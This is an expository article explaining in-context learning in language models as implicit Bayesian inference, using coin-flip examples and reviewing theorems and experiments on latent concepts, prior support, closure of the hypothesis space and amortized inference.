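# In-context learning as Bayesian inference over a prior fixed in pretraining

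## What does it mean to call in-context learning Bayesian?

In-context learning is a language model's improvement at a task due to examples or other information in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model, and they determine how it assigns those probabilities. Developers set the weights during a long first phase called pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token in a huge body of text. After each batch, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. In-context learning happens after pretraining and leaves the weights fixed, so each new prompt starts from the same weights.

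*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a short prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye" and an arrow. A competent model continues with "au revoir", though no instruction mentions translation. If the prompt instead paired "hello" with "HELLO" and "thank you" with "THANK YOU", the model would probably continue with "GOODBYE".

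The term "in-context learning" goes back to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, and found that performance generally rose with the number of examples and that larger models gained more from them. Some of their tasks were unlikely to appear directly in the pretraining text, such as using an invented word in a sentence after a single definition. Most later theory has kept to this format of inputs paired with outputs. Lampinen and colleagues argue that the term should also cover learning from anything else early in a text that improves prediction later in it, including instructions, role descriptions and explanations.

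In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch when it processes the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. The Bayesian account is an attempt to answer this question. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces the account to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In that paper's example, the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Short biographies in the pretraining text tend to run from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such a text well, a model has to infer from its opening what sort of document it is. By making the same inference from the prompt, the model identifies the biography pattern.

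The survey also covers work that looks for the circuits behind in-context learning, or that compares it to regression or to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. These explanations mostly concern how a network computes its prediction, so they can be compatible with the Bayesian account, which concerns what the network predicts.

### A reasoner with two coins

Bayesian inference starts from a hypothesis space, the set of possibilities over which a reasoner spreads probability. The prior is how the reasoner spreads it before seeing any data. Each hypothesis also gives the data some probability, its likelihood, and Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis once the data are in:

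P(h | data) = P(data | h) × P(h) ÷ P(data)

P(data) is the sum of P(data | h) × P(h) over all hypotheses h. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a reasoner has a coin of unknown bias and considers only two possibilities, equally likely, that it lands heads with probability 0.5 or 0.8. The coin actually lands heads with probability 0.2, and ten flips produce two heads.

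| Chance of heads | Prior | Likelihood of these ten flips | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 | 0.998 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8² × 0.2⁸ ≈ 0.0000016 | 0.002 |

To predict the next flip, the reasoner averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighting each by the hypothesis's posterior probability. This average, called the posterior predictive, is 0.998 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 0.8, or almost exactly 0.5. It is the quantity to compare with a language model's output, which also gives probabilities for what comes next and doesn't show any hypotheses behind them.

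More flips do not help. Every further ten flips with two heads multiply the odds in favour of the fair coin by about 600, so the reasoner grows more certain of a false hypothesis, and the forecast stays at 0.5 while heads keep coming up one time in five. This happens because the prior's support, meaning the possibilities to which it gives weight, excludes the 0.2 coin. That coin has a prior probability of zero, which stays zero when Bayes' rule multiplies it by a likelihood. Statisticians call a hypothesis space misspecified when it does not contain the process that produced the data.

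Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, write of any agent that learns only by conditioning that "its beliefs always remain within the support of its prior." They add that, under fairly mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the available hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, where divergence is the average extra prediction loss per observation. This loss is usually measured in bits, and one bit is the loss from giving probability one half to what then happens. Suppose a coin's true bias is 0.2 and the prior includes only biases of 0.5 and 0.8. The extra loss is 0.28 bits per flip for 0.5 and 1.2 bits for 0.8, so the posterior concentrates on 0.5, and the extra loss stays at 0.28 bits per flip however many flips the agent sees.

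A human statistician would probably not accept this. If the coin were fair, 20 or fewer heads in 100 flips would occur less than once in a billion tries. Gelman and Shalizi argue that good statistical practice is largely a matter of noticing such misfits and enlarging the model, and give an example from their own work on American voting. They had assumed that income shifts votes by the same amount in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed otherwise, so they let the effect vary by state and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states. No posterior probability had prompted the change. They also think that adding a "none of the above" hypothesis at the start helps little, because the reasoner would need to know how probable the data are under it.

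### What a prompt might be doing

If the coin is a task and the flips are the examples in a prompt, the question in Brown and colleagues' footnote becomes a choice between two interpretations.

On the selection reading, the model learns a set of possible tasks or concepts in pretraining, and a prompt only shifts probability among them. The translation prompt works because the pretraining text contained plenty of French beside English, and two word pairs are enough to indicate which existing skill is wanted. Xie and colleagues write the model's prediction as a posterior predictive, an average over concepts weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. Under the conditions of their theorem, one concept dominates once there are enough examples. If a task were outside the learned set, the model would settle on the closest task in the set, as in the case of the 0.2 coin, and further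 examples would only make it more confident in that task.

On the growth reading, a prompt can also give the model a hypothesis it lacked, as happens to the reasoner who first thinks of a coin that lands heads one time in five. If the reasoner thinks of this coin after the ten flips, then goes back and gives all three coins equal prior weight, the posterior on the new coin is 0.87 and the forecast drops from 0.5 to 0.24. Bayes' rule gives these numbers once the coin is among the hypotheses, but the reasoner did not add the coin by applying the rule. Decision theorists call this step awareness growth. Discussing Hume and causal learning in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) makes the related point that updating explains how probabilities change over a domain of hypotheses but leaves open how the learner came to have hypotheses with that content.

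The two readings are harder to tell apart than the coin story suggests. Wu points out that work on hierarchical Bayesian models distinguishes the hypotheses a model can represent from those it is currently evaluating. A hypothesis may therefore be new to the set being evaluated even though the model could always represent it.

Forecasts can also look alike. Suppose a reasoner gave the 0.2 coin a prior weight of 1 in 100 from the beginning and split the rest evenly between the other two. After two heads in ten flips, this reasoner's forecast is 0.46, close to the forecast of someone who had never thought of the 0.2 coin. After 20 heads in 100, it is 0.20. An observer who saw only the forecasts would see them stay near one half and then fall to 0.2, and could easily mistake ordinary updating for the discovery of a new possibility.

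### Three claims under one name

People who call in-context learning Bayesian may be asserting any of three things, and evidence for one easily passes for evidence for the others.

The mildest version is a claim about behaviour, that the model's forecasts move roughly as a Bayesian reasoner's would as examples accumulate. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking a range of fairly small open models to predict the next flip of a coin. Every model leaned towards heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction training mostly gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 per cent even when the prompt stated a different bias in words. Actual flips in the prompt changed the forecasts much more. Three flips improved them noticeably, although a hundred did not bring them fully into line with the coin's bias. When the bias changed halfway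 through a run, a Bayesian updater that gradually discounts old flips matched the forecasts better than one that weighs all flips equally.

*BayesBench* (2026), a set of tests that includes a similar coin task, compares models with a reasoner who initially treats every bias as equally likely. After t flips with n heads, that reasoner puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (n + 1) ÷ (t + 2), so two heads in ten flips give 0.25. The models' forecasts generally moved in the right direction, but larger models often pushed theirs towards 0 or 1 when the reasoner's forecast was far from both. The behavioural claim therefore holds only approximately for these models.

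Calling in-context learning Bayesian also implies little about the model's internal computation. Gupta and colleagues state that they are not claiming the models are explicitly Bayesian. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep learning theory, describes the usual view, in which the network's computation approximates the mapping from data to forecast that Bayes' rule would define, without running the rule over a written-down prior.

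A further claim is that the model behaves as if its prior were the pretraining distribution, the mix of tasks or concepts in its pretraining text. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, could check this directly because they made the training data. They trained one small transformer, the network design behind most language models, on flips from coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, and another on flips from coins with every bias equally likely. They then tested both on the same sequences from coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the network with the narrower training was 2.293 bits lower. For two ideal Bayesian forecasters with the corresponding priors, the difference is 2.290 bits. Judging by its forecasts, each network had taken on the prior of its own training data.

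This claim can be false even if the behavioural one is true. For example, a network might update correctly from a prior broader than the set of tasks it saw. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) notes that the Bayesian predictor minimises the pretraining loss, and adds that, in experiments, the diversity of the training tasks seems to determine which prior a network follows. The claim is even harder to test for a model trained on web text, because nobody can write the distribution of that text down as a prior over tasks. The lean towards heads may well reflect how people write about coins, but that is a guess.

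The strongest claim is closure, meaning that pretraining fixes the hypothesis space and no prompt can add to it. The theorem of Xie and colleagues does not establish this. It shows that in-context learning succeeds under conditions that include the prompt's concept belonging to the pretraining family, but it does not cover concepts outside that family. Their experiments offer some support for closure, since a small transformer trained on five artificial concepts failed on prompts built from unfamiliar ones. Feder and Urbanke found a close analogue of the stuck coin forecast when they scrambled the token labels of a source so that it no longer fitted the structure of the training family. After 1,024 tokens, the network's loss was still about 2.3 bits per token higher than that of a forecaster who knew the source. The ideal Bayesian predictor for that family had almost exactly the same excess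 loss.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) report a result that seems to suggest the opposite in *Learning to Learn a Language*. They trained a network only on the output of randomly generated artificial processes, with no human language, then froze its weights and fed it Wikipedia text in six languages. Its prediction loss began at 8 bits per byte, the level of random guessing, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes.

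Whether this counts against closure depends on what the space contained. Random noise in the artificial processes ensures that the training prior gives every finite sequence of tokens some positive probability, so in a weak sense no text lies outside it. But the 0.5 coin and the 0.8 coin also give positive probability to every finite run of heads and tails, and the reasoner who has only those two never forecasts 0.2. Support over sequences is easy to obtain, so the closure claim has to be about support over the processes that generate them.

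A closed space can also be large. A reasoner who allows every constant bias from 0 to 1 learns the 0.2 coin easily, but still has a closed space, which excludes a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. Success on an unfamiliar task is evidence against closure only if there is an independent way to know what the space contained beforehand. There often is for coins and for small networks trained on synthetic data, but for a model pretrained on much of the web, what the space contained is usually debatable.

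## How does inferring a latent concept explain in-context learning?

To turn the biography example into a theorem, Xie and colleagues had to specify how documents and prompts are generated. They used hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes from step to step. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state, and the probabilities for each token depend on the hidden state at that step. In their artificial data, the hidden state pairs an entity, such as Einstein, with a property, such as nationality. That pair produces the token "German". If the entity stays the same and the property changes to occupation, the next token is "physicist".

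A concept θ is the table of probabilities for moving from one hidden state to another. Under the biography concept, a name tends to be followed by a nationality and then an occupation, while under another concept it might be followed by a birthplace and then a date. Each pretraining document follows a single concept drawn from a prior p(θ), so the pretraining distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models. The concept is latent because it is never written in the text.

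Prompts are generated differently from pretraining documents. Someone fixes a concept θ*, in this case biographies, and generates n short, independent examples from it, such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". A delimiter such as a line break separates the examples, and the unfinished "Marie Curie was" comes last. Each example reads like part of a biography, but the joins do not, because a biography would continue from "German" to "physicist" while the prompt jumps to another person. A prompt with many examples contains many such jumps, so its probability under the pretraining distribution is very low. Standard theorems on Bayesian convergence typically assume independent data, or data drawn from the reasoner's own model. Prompts satisfy neither condition, and much of the proof deals with the joins.

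### How the examples single out a concept

The theorem takes for granted that the network reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly; whether training brings a network close to it is a separate question. Given an exact fit, the network's prediction is the posterior predictive:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) × p(θ | prompt) dθ

This is the same kind of weighted average as the coin forecast, with concepts in place of coins. By Bayes' rule, the weight of θ is proportional to p(prompt | θ) × p(θ). Dividing every weight by the same number leaves the average unchanged, so Xie and colleagues divide by p(prompt | θ*), the probability of the prompt under the right concept. They then define

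r_n(θ) = (1/n) × log [p(prompt | θ) ÷ p(prompt | θ*)]

This is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. The weight of each concept becomes exp(n × r_n(θ)) × p(θ).

For the right concept, the ratio is one, so r_n is zero and the exponential stays at one however long the prompt is. For any other concept, if r_n settles at a negative value, the exponential shrinks towards zero as n increases. Eventually only the biography concept contributes to the average, and the network predicts "Polish" as it would in the middle of a biography of Marie Curie.

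Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nationality follows a name with probability 0.5 in biographies and 0.05 under a rival concept, while the jump to a new person is twice as probable under the rival. Each example then multiplies the rival's relative weight by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which makes r_n about −1.6. After five examples the rival has 0.0003 of its initial relative weight. But if the jump were 20 times as probable under the rival, each example would double the rival's relative weight, and the network would put more and more weight on the wrong concept. Improbable jumps have little effect on the relative weights as long as they are about equally improbable under every concept.

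The general result has the same structure. As the number of examples grows, the limit of r_n(θ) lies below

−(KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_k) + ε_start + ε_delim

Here k is the number of tokens in an example. KL_j is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at token j, the average extra loss from predicting that token with θ when the prompt follows θ*. It is the same measure as the 0.28 bits per flip in the coin example. The term ε_start accounts for the unusual way prompt examples begin, and ε_delim for the unusual transitions around the delimiter. Xie and colleagues call θ* distinguishable if, for every other concept, the summed divergences exceed the two errors. They prove in their first theorem that if θ* is distinguishable, the network's top prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of examples goes to infinity.

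The errors arise once per example, whereas every additional token adds a divergence. Longer examples therefore make the condition easier to meet. Tokens in the inputs count as well as those in the answers, since "Albert Einstein was" is already some evidence of a biography. A small test on GPT-3 weakly supports the prediction that longer examples help, with differences of about one percentage point. On a text-completion task with short test items, accuracy was 70.7 per cent with five long examples in the prompt and 69.8 per cent with five short ones. Repeating the short examples to lengthen the prompt gave 69.6 per cent.

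The condition fails when the concepts form a continuum, because some are then arbitrarily close to θ*. Two further theorems cover such cases. Concepts too close to tell apart make nearly the same predictions, so mistaking one for another adds little error, and the remaining error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

### What the theorem assumes about the prompt

The proof uses five assumptions. The first is that certain hidden states always produce the delimiter and no others can, so a line break marks the end of an example. The second limits how much more probable a delimiter may be under a wrong concept than under the right one. These two assumptions let Xie and colleagues treat the joined examples as almost independent, with a bounded error at each join.

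The third assumption is that the hidden states in which examples start resemble those that follow a line break in an actual biography. Otherwise a network could identify the biography concept and still mispredict what follows "Marie Curie was". The fifth assumption is a set of regularity conditions. The prior must cover the whole family of concepts, and the right concept must allow any hidden state to follow any other and any token to appear. If it did not, the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" might have zero probability in a biography, and a single join between examples would rule out the right concept permanently.

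The fourth assumption, well-specification, is that the prompt's concept θ* belongs to the pretraining family. In the derivation, every weight except that of θ* goes to zero. If θ* were outside the family, it would have no prior weight, so all the weights would shrink toward zero. The concept whose weight shrank most slowly would then end up with nearly all the probability, as the fair coin did.

The theorem thus assumes that the space of concepts is closed, so it cannot be evidence that the space is closed. Xie and colleagues list misspecified prompts among the problems for future work. They also suggest that, if a concept divides into content and syntax, a network that has learned general operations such as copying or reordering might handle some unfamiliar concepts that combine familiar content and syntax in a new way.

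### A test with five artificial concepts

To test the account, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC. It has ten entities, ten properties and five equally probable concepts, each a random table of transitions between properties. The entity stays the same from one token to the next with a probability of at least 0.9, much as a biography stays with one person. The 1,000 training documents contain about ten million tokens, all meaningless strings of letters. Xie and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time. They then tested the networks on prompts with 0 to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each, using 2,500 prompts for every combination of number and length.

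Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples for both kinds of network. This happened even though all the examples in a prompt began with the same property, which may have violated the third assumption. More examples did not help when the training documents followed only one concept or had random transitions. The mixture of concepts therefore seems to matter, and exposure to every possible transition is not enough.

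Some oddities of GPT-3 also appeared in these small-scale experiments. Accuracy varied by 10 to 40 per cent depending on the order of the same four examples. In a variant with twelve concepts and more predictable transitions, a few examples gave worse results than none, though accuracy could recover with more. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unnatural joins between examples interfere with the network's predictions at first.

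The effect of network size is harder to explain with the theory. The results below are for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each.

| Network | Loss on held-out documents | In-context accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2 ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2 ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7 ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8 ± 1.1 |

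The 16-layer transformer was more accurate than the 12-layer one at the same loss, but their intervals overlap, and with a vocabulary of 150 both reached about 98 per cent. The LSTM is stronger evidence that loss alone doesn't determine accuracy. Its loss was slightly worse than the 16-layer transformer's, but its accuracy was 11 points higher. A theory that assumes an exact fit to the pretraining distribution cannot explain such differences. One possible reason is that prompts are so rare under that distribution that a network can mishandle them with almost no increase in pretraining loss.

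The failure on unfamiliar concepts, also found with GINC, offers some support for closure. When prompts followed five new random concepts, additional examples did not help the four-layer transformer. A concept in GINC is only a table of transitions between properties, so the entities, properties and tokens were all familiar. But a network that broke down on unusual input would also score badly, so the two explanations cannot be separated by accuracy alone.

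A better test is to calculate in advance how badly a reasoner with the closed space should do, as Feder and Urbanke did for the scrambled-label experiment. Each token in their training data stood for a pair of symbols that followed independent chains. Scrambling the labels made the chains depend on each other. A predictor that can represent only independent chains never learns to use that dependence, so its lasting extra loss equals the information the dependence carries. They calculated this loss as 0.966 bits per token for one group of sources and 2.237 for another, whose transitions were more concentrated. The transformer's measured losses were close to these predictions, at 1.040 bits and the 2.3 bits mentioned earlier, so its failure was about as large as a misspecified hypothesis space implies. Both experiments used small networks trained on narrow families, so they are weak evidence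 about a network trained on far more varied text.

### Which assumptions later theorems drop

Later work has removed most of the restrictions in the original theorem. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, allow almost any mixture of tasks instead of hidden Markov models, and the network only has to approximate the pretraining distribution. The prompt can also be finite, and the length it needs grows at most polynomially as the required error falls and the required confidence rises. Their result assumes that text on the two sides of a line break is nearly independent within each task, that every token has some minimum probability, and that the tasks differ sufficiently from one another.

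In the setting Wies and colleagues study, the likelihood of a wrong task relative to the right one falls exponentially with the number of examples. This happens even when the labels in the examples are randomly flipped, since the rest of each example is enough to identify the task. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Their assumptions nearly guarantee this conclusion, because each task has to be a component of the pretraining mixture, with a prior probability above a fixed minimum. The researchers note evidence that models do learn tasks absent from pretraining, but they leave open how to extend their analysis to such tasks.

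*What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a still more general model, which includes that of Xie and colleagues as a special case. With t examples, an ideally trained network's average log loss exceeds that of the best concept in the family by at most log(1/p) ÷ t, where p is the prior probability of that concept. This bound falls quickly as t grows, but the best concept in the family may still be a poor one. Suppose the reasoner who considers only coins with biases of 0.5 and 0.8 sees 100 flips of a coin with bias 0.2. The reasoner's total log loss is guaranteed to be at most one bit more than that of someone who assumed a fair coin throughout, but it is about 28 bits more than that of someone who knew the true bias.

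In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) also relate the speed of learning to prior probability. They allow tasks that vary continuously and examples that depend on one another, and prove that the posterior concentrates on the true task θ* at a rate set by log(1/π(θ*)) ÷ T. Here T is the number of examples and π(θ*) is the prior density at the true task. A heavy-tailed prior, whose density falls off slowly away from the centre, therefore allows unusual tasks to be learned from far fewer examples. For a task ten standard deviations from the centre, log(1/π) is about 51 under a normal distribution and about 10 under a Student-t distribution with the same variance and three degrees of freedom.

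Their experiments with transformers on linear regression support this. Networks trained on light-tailed priors did best on tasks near the centre, and those trained on heavy-tailed priors did best far from it. The heavy-tailed advantage disappeared when training included only a small number of tasks, because heavy-tailed priors need more tasks to learn from. Even heavy tails don't help with tasks outside the prior's support. Azizian and Hasan's refined version of the theorem includes this case, π(θ*) = 0, and the error no longer goes to zero.

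Even when the space of concepts is closed, a model can have a lot to learn from a prompt. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) studies a pretraining mixture of a few types of function, such as straight lines and curves of a certain kind, each containing infinitely many functions. The model first has to infer the type from the prompt. The probability of the wrong types falls exponentially with the number of examples, which leaves the ordinary difficulty of estimating one function within the right type. In the paper's experiments, a transformer needed only a few examples to come close to a predictor that knew the type from the start.

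Test tasks in this theory come from the same mixture as the training tasks, and only the distribution of inputs may shift. The error bound has the true type's prior probability in a denominator, so it guarantees nothing for a type that was absent from pretraining. But the exact line in a test prompt almost certainly never occurred in training, so a task can be new to the network and still lie well inside its hypothesis space.

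*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) draws a common distinction between skill recognition, which selects a data-generating function seen in pretraining, and skill learning, which acquires a new one. It places the theories of Xie, Wies and Zhang and their colleagues under recognition. It places experiments in which networks trained on linear functions fit new linear functions under learning. If fitting a new linear function counts as skill learning, then skill learning is compatible with a closed space.

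The survey puts Hahn and Goyal's (2023) *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* under both headings. The paper replaces the fixed list of concepts with a grammar that builds documents by combining operations. One operation might find a country's capital, and another might repeat a given operation for a series of objects. The description length D of a task is the number of nodes in the tree of operations that expresses it. When an ideal predictor of such text receives prompts with more and more examples, its total number of errors is, on average, at most a constant times R_n + D, where R_n is the added complexity of repeating an operation n times rather than performing it once.

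The reasoning behind the bound starts with two explanations for a prompt that lists countries with their capitals: either the pattern is a coincidence, or a repeated operation produced it. In a corpus full of repeated operations, the second explanation soon becomes more probable, especially if the operation is simple. Each mistake gives the model information about the task, so the model cannot make many mistakes on a task with a short description.

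Hahn and Goyal contrast their "open-ended hypothesis space" with the fixed set in Xie and colleagues' theorem. Hahn and Goyal's space is open-ended because it is infinite, with no largest task. It is still closed, because their grammar gives every combination of operations some probability from the start, however small, and their theorem covers only tasks that some combination can express.

Hahn and Goyal's experiments go further than their theorem. They trained transformers on documents about 30 objects and ten random functions between them. Training on data modelled on GINC did not prepare the networks for the test tasks, but after training on documents generated by programs in a small language with loops and variables, the largest networks solved the simpler tasks almost perfectly. Hahn and Goyal also kept two of the functions from ever occurring in the same program. On tasks that required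 checking relations involving both, accuracy dropped noticeably only in some of the most complex cases. The largest network could not apply one of these functions to the result of the other in a single step, but even the smallest succeeded when the examples in the prompt included the intermediate result before the answer.

A prior identical to the training distribution would give zero probability to any program that uses both functions. The networks' success therefore suggests that they behaved as if their prior were broader than Hahn and Goyal's training data. That counts against equating the prior with the pretraining distribution, but it is consistent with closure, since a space of all combinations of the ten functions would contain these tasks. The theorem does not explain the extra breadth, because it describes an ideal predictor of the training distribution.

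## Why would next-token training produce a Bayesian predictor?

The theorems about latent concepts assume that the network already reproduces its pretraining distribution, exactly or nearly. Nobody programs the network to apply Bayes' rule, and training only reduces its log loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Counting coin flips is the easiest way to see why this should lead to Bayesian forecasts.

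Suppose a developer generates 1,000 training sequences of coin flips, 500 with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 and 500 with one that lands heads with probability 0.8, and keeps no record of which coin produced which sequence. About 20 sequences from the first coin and 320 from the second begin with two heads. Of these 340 sequences, about 260 continue with a third head (4 from the first coin and 256 from the second). So when a training sequence begins with two heads, the next flip is heads about 76.5 per cent of the time.

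Bayes' rule gives the same figure. Two heads raise the probability of the 0.8 coin from one half to 320/340, or 0.94, so the posterior predictive is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or 0.765. The sequences that begin with two heads already contain the two coins in their posterior proportions. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such data as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule. Forecasting the posterior predictive minimizes expected log loss on these sequences. If the next flip is heads with probability p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p.

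The general derivation follows the same steps. Draw a task θ from a prior P(θ), then a sequence x from P(x | θ). The expected loss of a predictor that gives sequences the probabilities q(x) is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) × [−log q(x)]

The predictor never sees θ, so q(x) is the same whichever task produced x. Summing over tasks first turns the expression into

−Σ_x P(x) log q(x), where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ)

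This equals the entropy of P, which no predictor can change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from P, which is zero only when q = P. The best predictor therefore gives each sequence its probability under the mixture of all tasks. Its forecast for the next token is the ratio P(x₁…x_t x_{t+1}) ÷ P(x₁…x_t), and Bayes' rule turns that ratio into

Σ_θ P(θ | x₁…x_t) × P(x_{t+1} | θ, x₁…x_t)

which is the posterior predictive. Feder and Urbanke put the result in a form that is useful for experiments: any predictor's expected loss is the ideal Bayesian predictor's loss plus the average divergence between their forecasts. On fresh sequences from the training distribution, a network's excess loss thus measures in bits how far its forecasts are from the Bayesian ones.

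### When the prior reduces to two counts

For coins with an unknown bias θ, statisticians often use a Beta(a, b) prior, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Multiplying it by the likelihood of the flips adds the number of heads to a and the number of tails to b. The forecast for heads is then the updated a ÷ (a + b). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which gives the (n + 1) ÷ (t + 2) rule for n heads in t flips. Beta(0.5, 0.5) favours biases near 0 and 1, and Beta(1, 5) favours coins that rarely land heads.

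| Prior | Before any flips | After one head | After 2 heads in 10 | After 20 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Beta(1, 5) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

After a single head the forecasts are far apart, but after a hundred flips they differ by less than 0.01. An experimenter trying to identify the prior a network has learned should therefore look at its early forecasts.

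An urn can produce the same probabilities without any coin. It starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. The probability of red follows the same rule as the probability of heads for a coin whose bias has a uniform prior. Each sequence of draws is therefore as likely as the matching sequence of flips, so training on urn data is indistinguishable from training on coin data. An ideal network trained on the urn would still make the posterior predictive forecasts for such a coin, even though the urn has no fixed bias. Training on log loss leads towards the conditional probabilities of the training distribution, and a theorist can often split that distribution into "tasks" in more than one way. This makes it harder to decide what the hypothesis space of a model trained on web text contains.

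The data don't have to arrive as separate sequences either. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent reading one endless stream, where both the agent and the source have finitely many internal states. The agent must therefore return to at least one of its states infinitely often. The stretches of data between these returns can serve as separate training sequences, with the source's state at the start of each stretch as the task.

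### Amortized inference

A conventional Bayesian program stores a prior and a likelihood and computes the posterior for each new dataset. In amortized inference, a network learns during training to map data to forecasts, then produces each forecast in a single pass. This is called amortized because the heavy computation happens once and is spread over all later uses.

The learned map need not contain any hypotheses. A sequence of 20 flips has about a million possible openings, and a table could record how often heads followed each one in the training set. With enough training data, the table would give nearly perfect Bayesian forecasts without representing a coin, a bias or a prior. Such a table isn't feasible for text, so a network has to treat many openings alike. For coins, it can do this by counting heads and tails.

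An ideal predictor's states form a grid with one point for each pair of heads and tails counts, so "heads, tails" leads to the same point as "tails, heads". Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on sequences of ten flips and found a very similar grid when they plotted its memory states in two dimensions. They point out that the training loss does not require the network to merge equivalent histories, and that in practice networks often keep some separate.

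*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned amortization into a general method called prior-data fitted networks. The user writes a program that samples functions from a chosen prior. Each training step draws a function and some data points from it, hides some of the outputs, and trains the transformer to predict them from the remaining points. The method never computes a posterior over functions and needs only samples from the prior, whereas standard methods need a formula for the posterior or the joint probability.

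They first tested the method on Gaussian processes, a type of prior over functions that gives a formula for the exact forecast. The transformer's predicted averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and its loss got closer to the optimum as it trained on more datasets. They then treated quantities such as the functions' smoothness as unknown, so the exact forecast no longer had a formula. The transformer had a lower loss than two standard approximations and was at least 200 times faster than either, not counting training time.

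Another network, trained only on data from randomly generated neural networks, classified examples from 20 real tables after seeing 30 labelled rows from each. It had the best average rank of the methods compared, ahead of the widely used XGBoost. Real tables do not come from random neural networks, so its prior was almost certainly incorrect, but it was apparently broad enough to be useful.

### How closely trained networks match the exact answer

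Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared LSTMs with exact Bayes-optimal agents on ten prediction tasks, including coins with the three priors in the table above, and on four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayesian agents, and ten separate training runs per task converged on the same behaviour. Training episodes lasted 20 steps, but in the examples shown the agreement continued to 30.

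The match between internal states was weaker. Mikulik and colleagues learned a translation between the states of the network and those of the Bayesian agent, then checked whether the translated states still produced the right outputs. Network states translated well into Bayesian states, but the reverse translation often failed. They think this is probably because the network gives "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" different states, whereas the Bayesian agent gives them the same one. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks' states translated well, probably because a random recurrent network gives almost every history its own state. Finding the right counts in a network's state is therefore poor evidence that training put them there, unless an untrained network fails the same test.

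Transformers match the Bayesian predictor less closely when the inference problem is harder. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that a ten-layer transformer approximated this predictor on regression tasks under varied settings, but did so less well as the numbers of input dimensions and prior components increased.

Feder and Urbanke's most demanding experiment suggests how well networks can predict without enumerating hypotheses. As in their scrambled-label experiment, each token stands for a pair of symbols, one from a set of two and one from a set of eight, but the assignment of pairs to the 16 tokens changes with every sequence. The ideal predictor sums over 259,459,200 distinct assignments. After 1,024 tokens, its loss was 0.038 bits per token above that of a forecaster who knew the source. By the same measure, two eight-layer networks with about 26 million weights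 each had an excess loss of 0.040 bits. Two-layer networks had 0.134 and 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the deeper networks infer the grouping from counts of which token follows which, but caution that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation".

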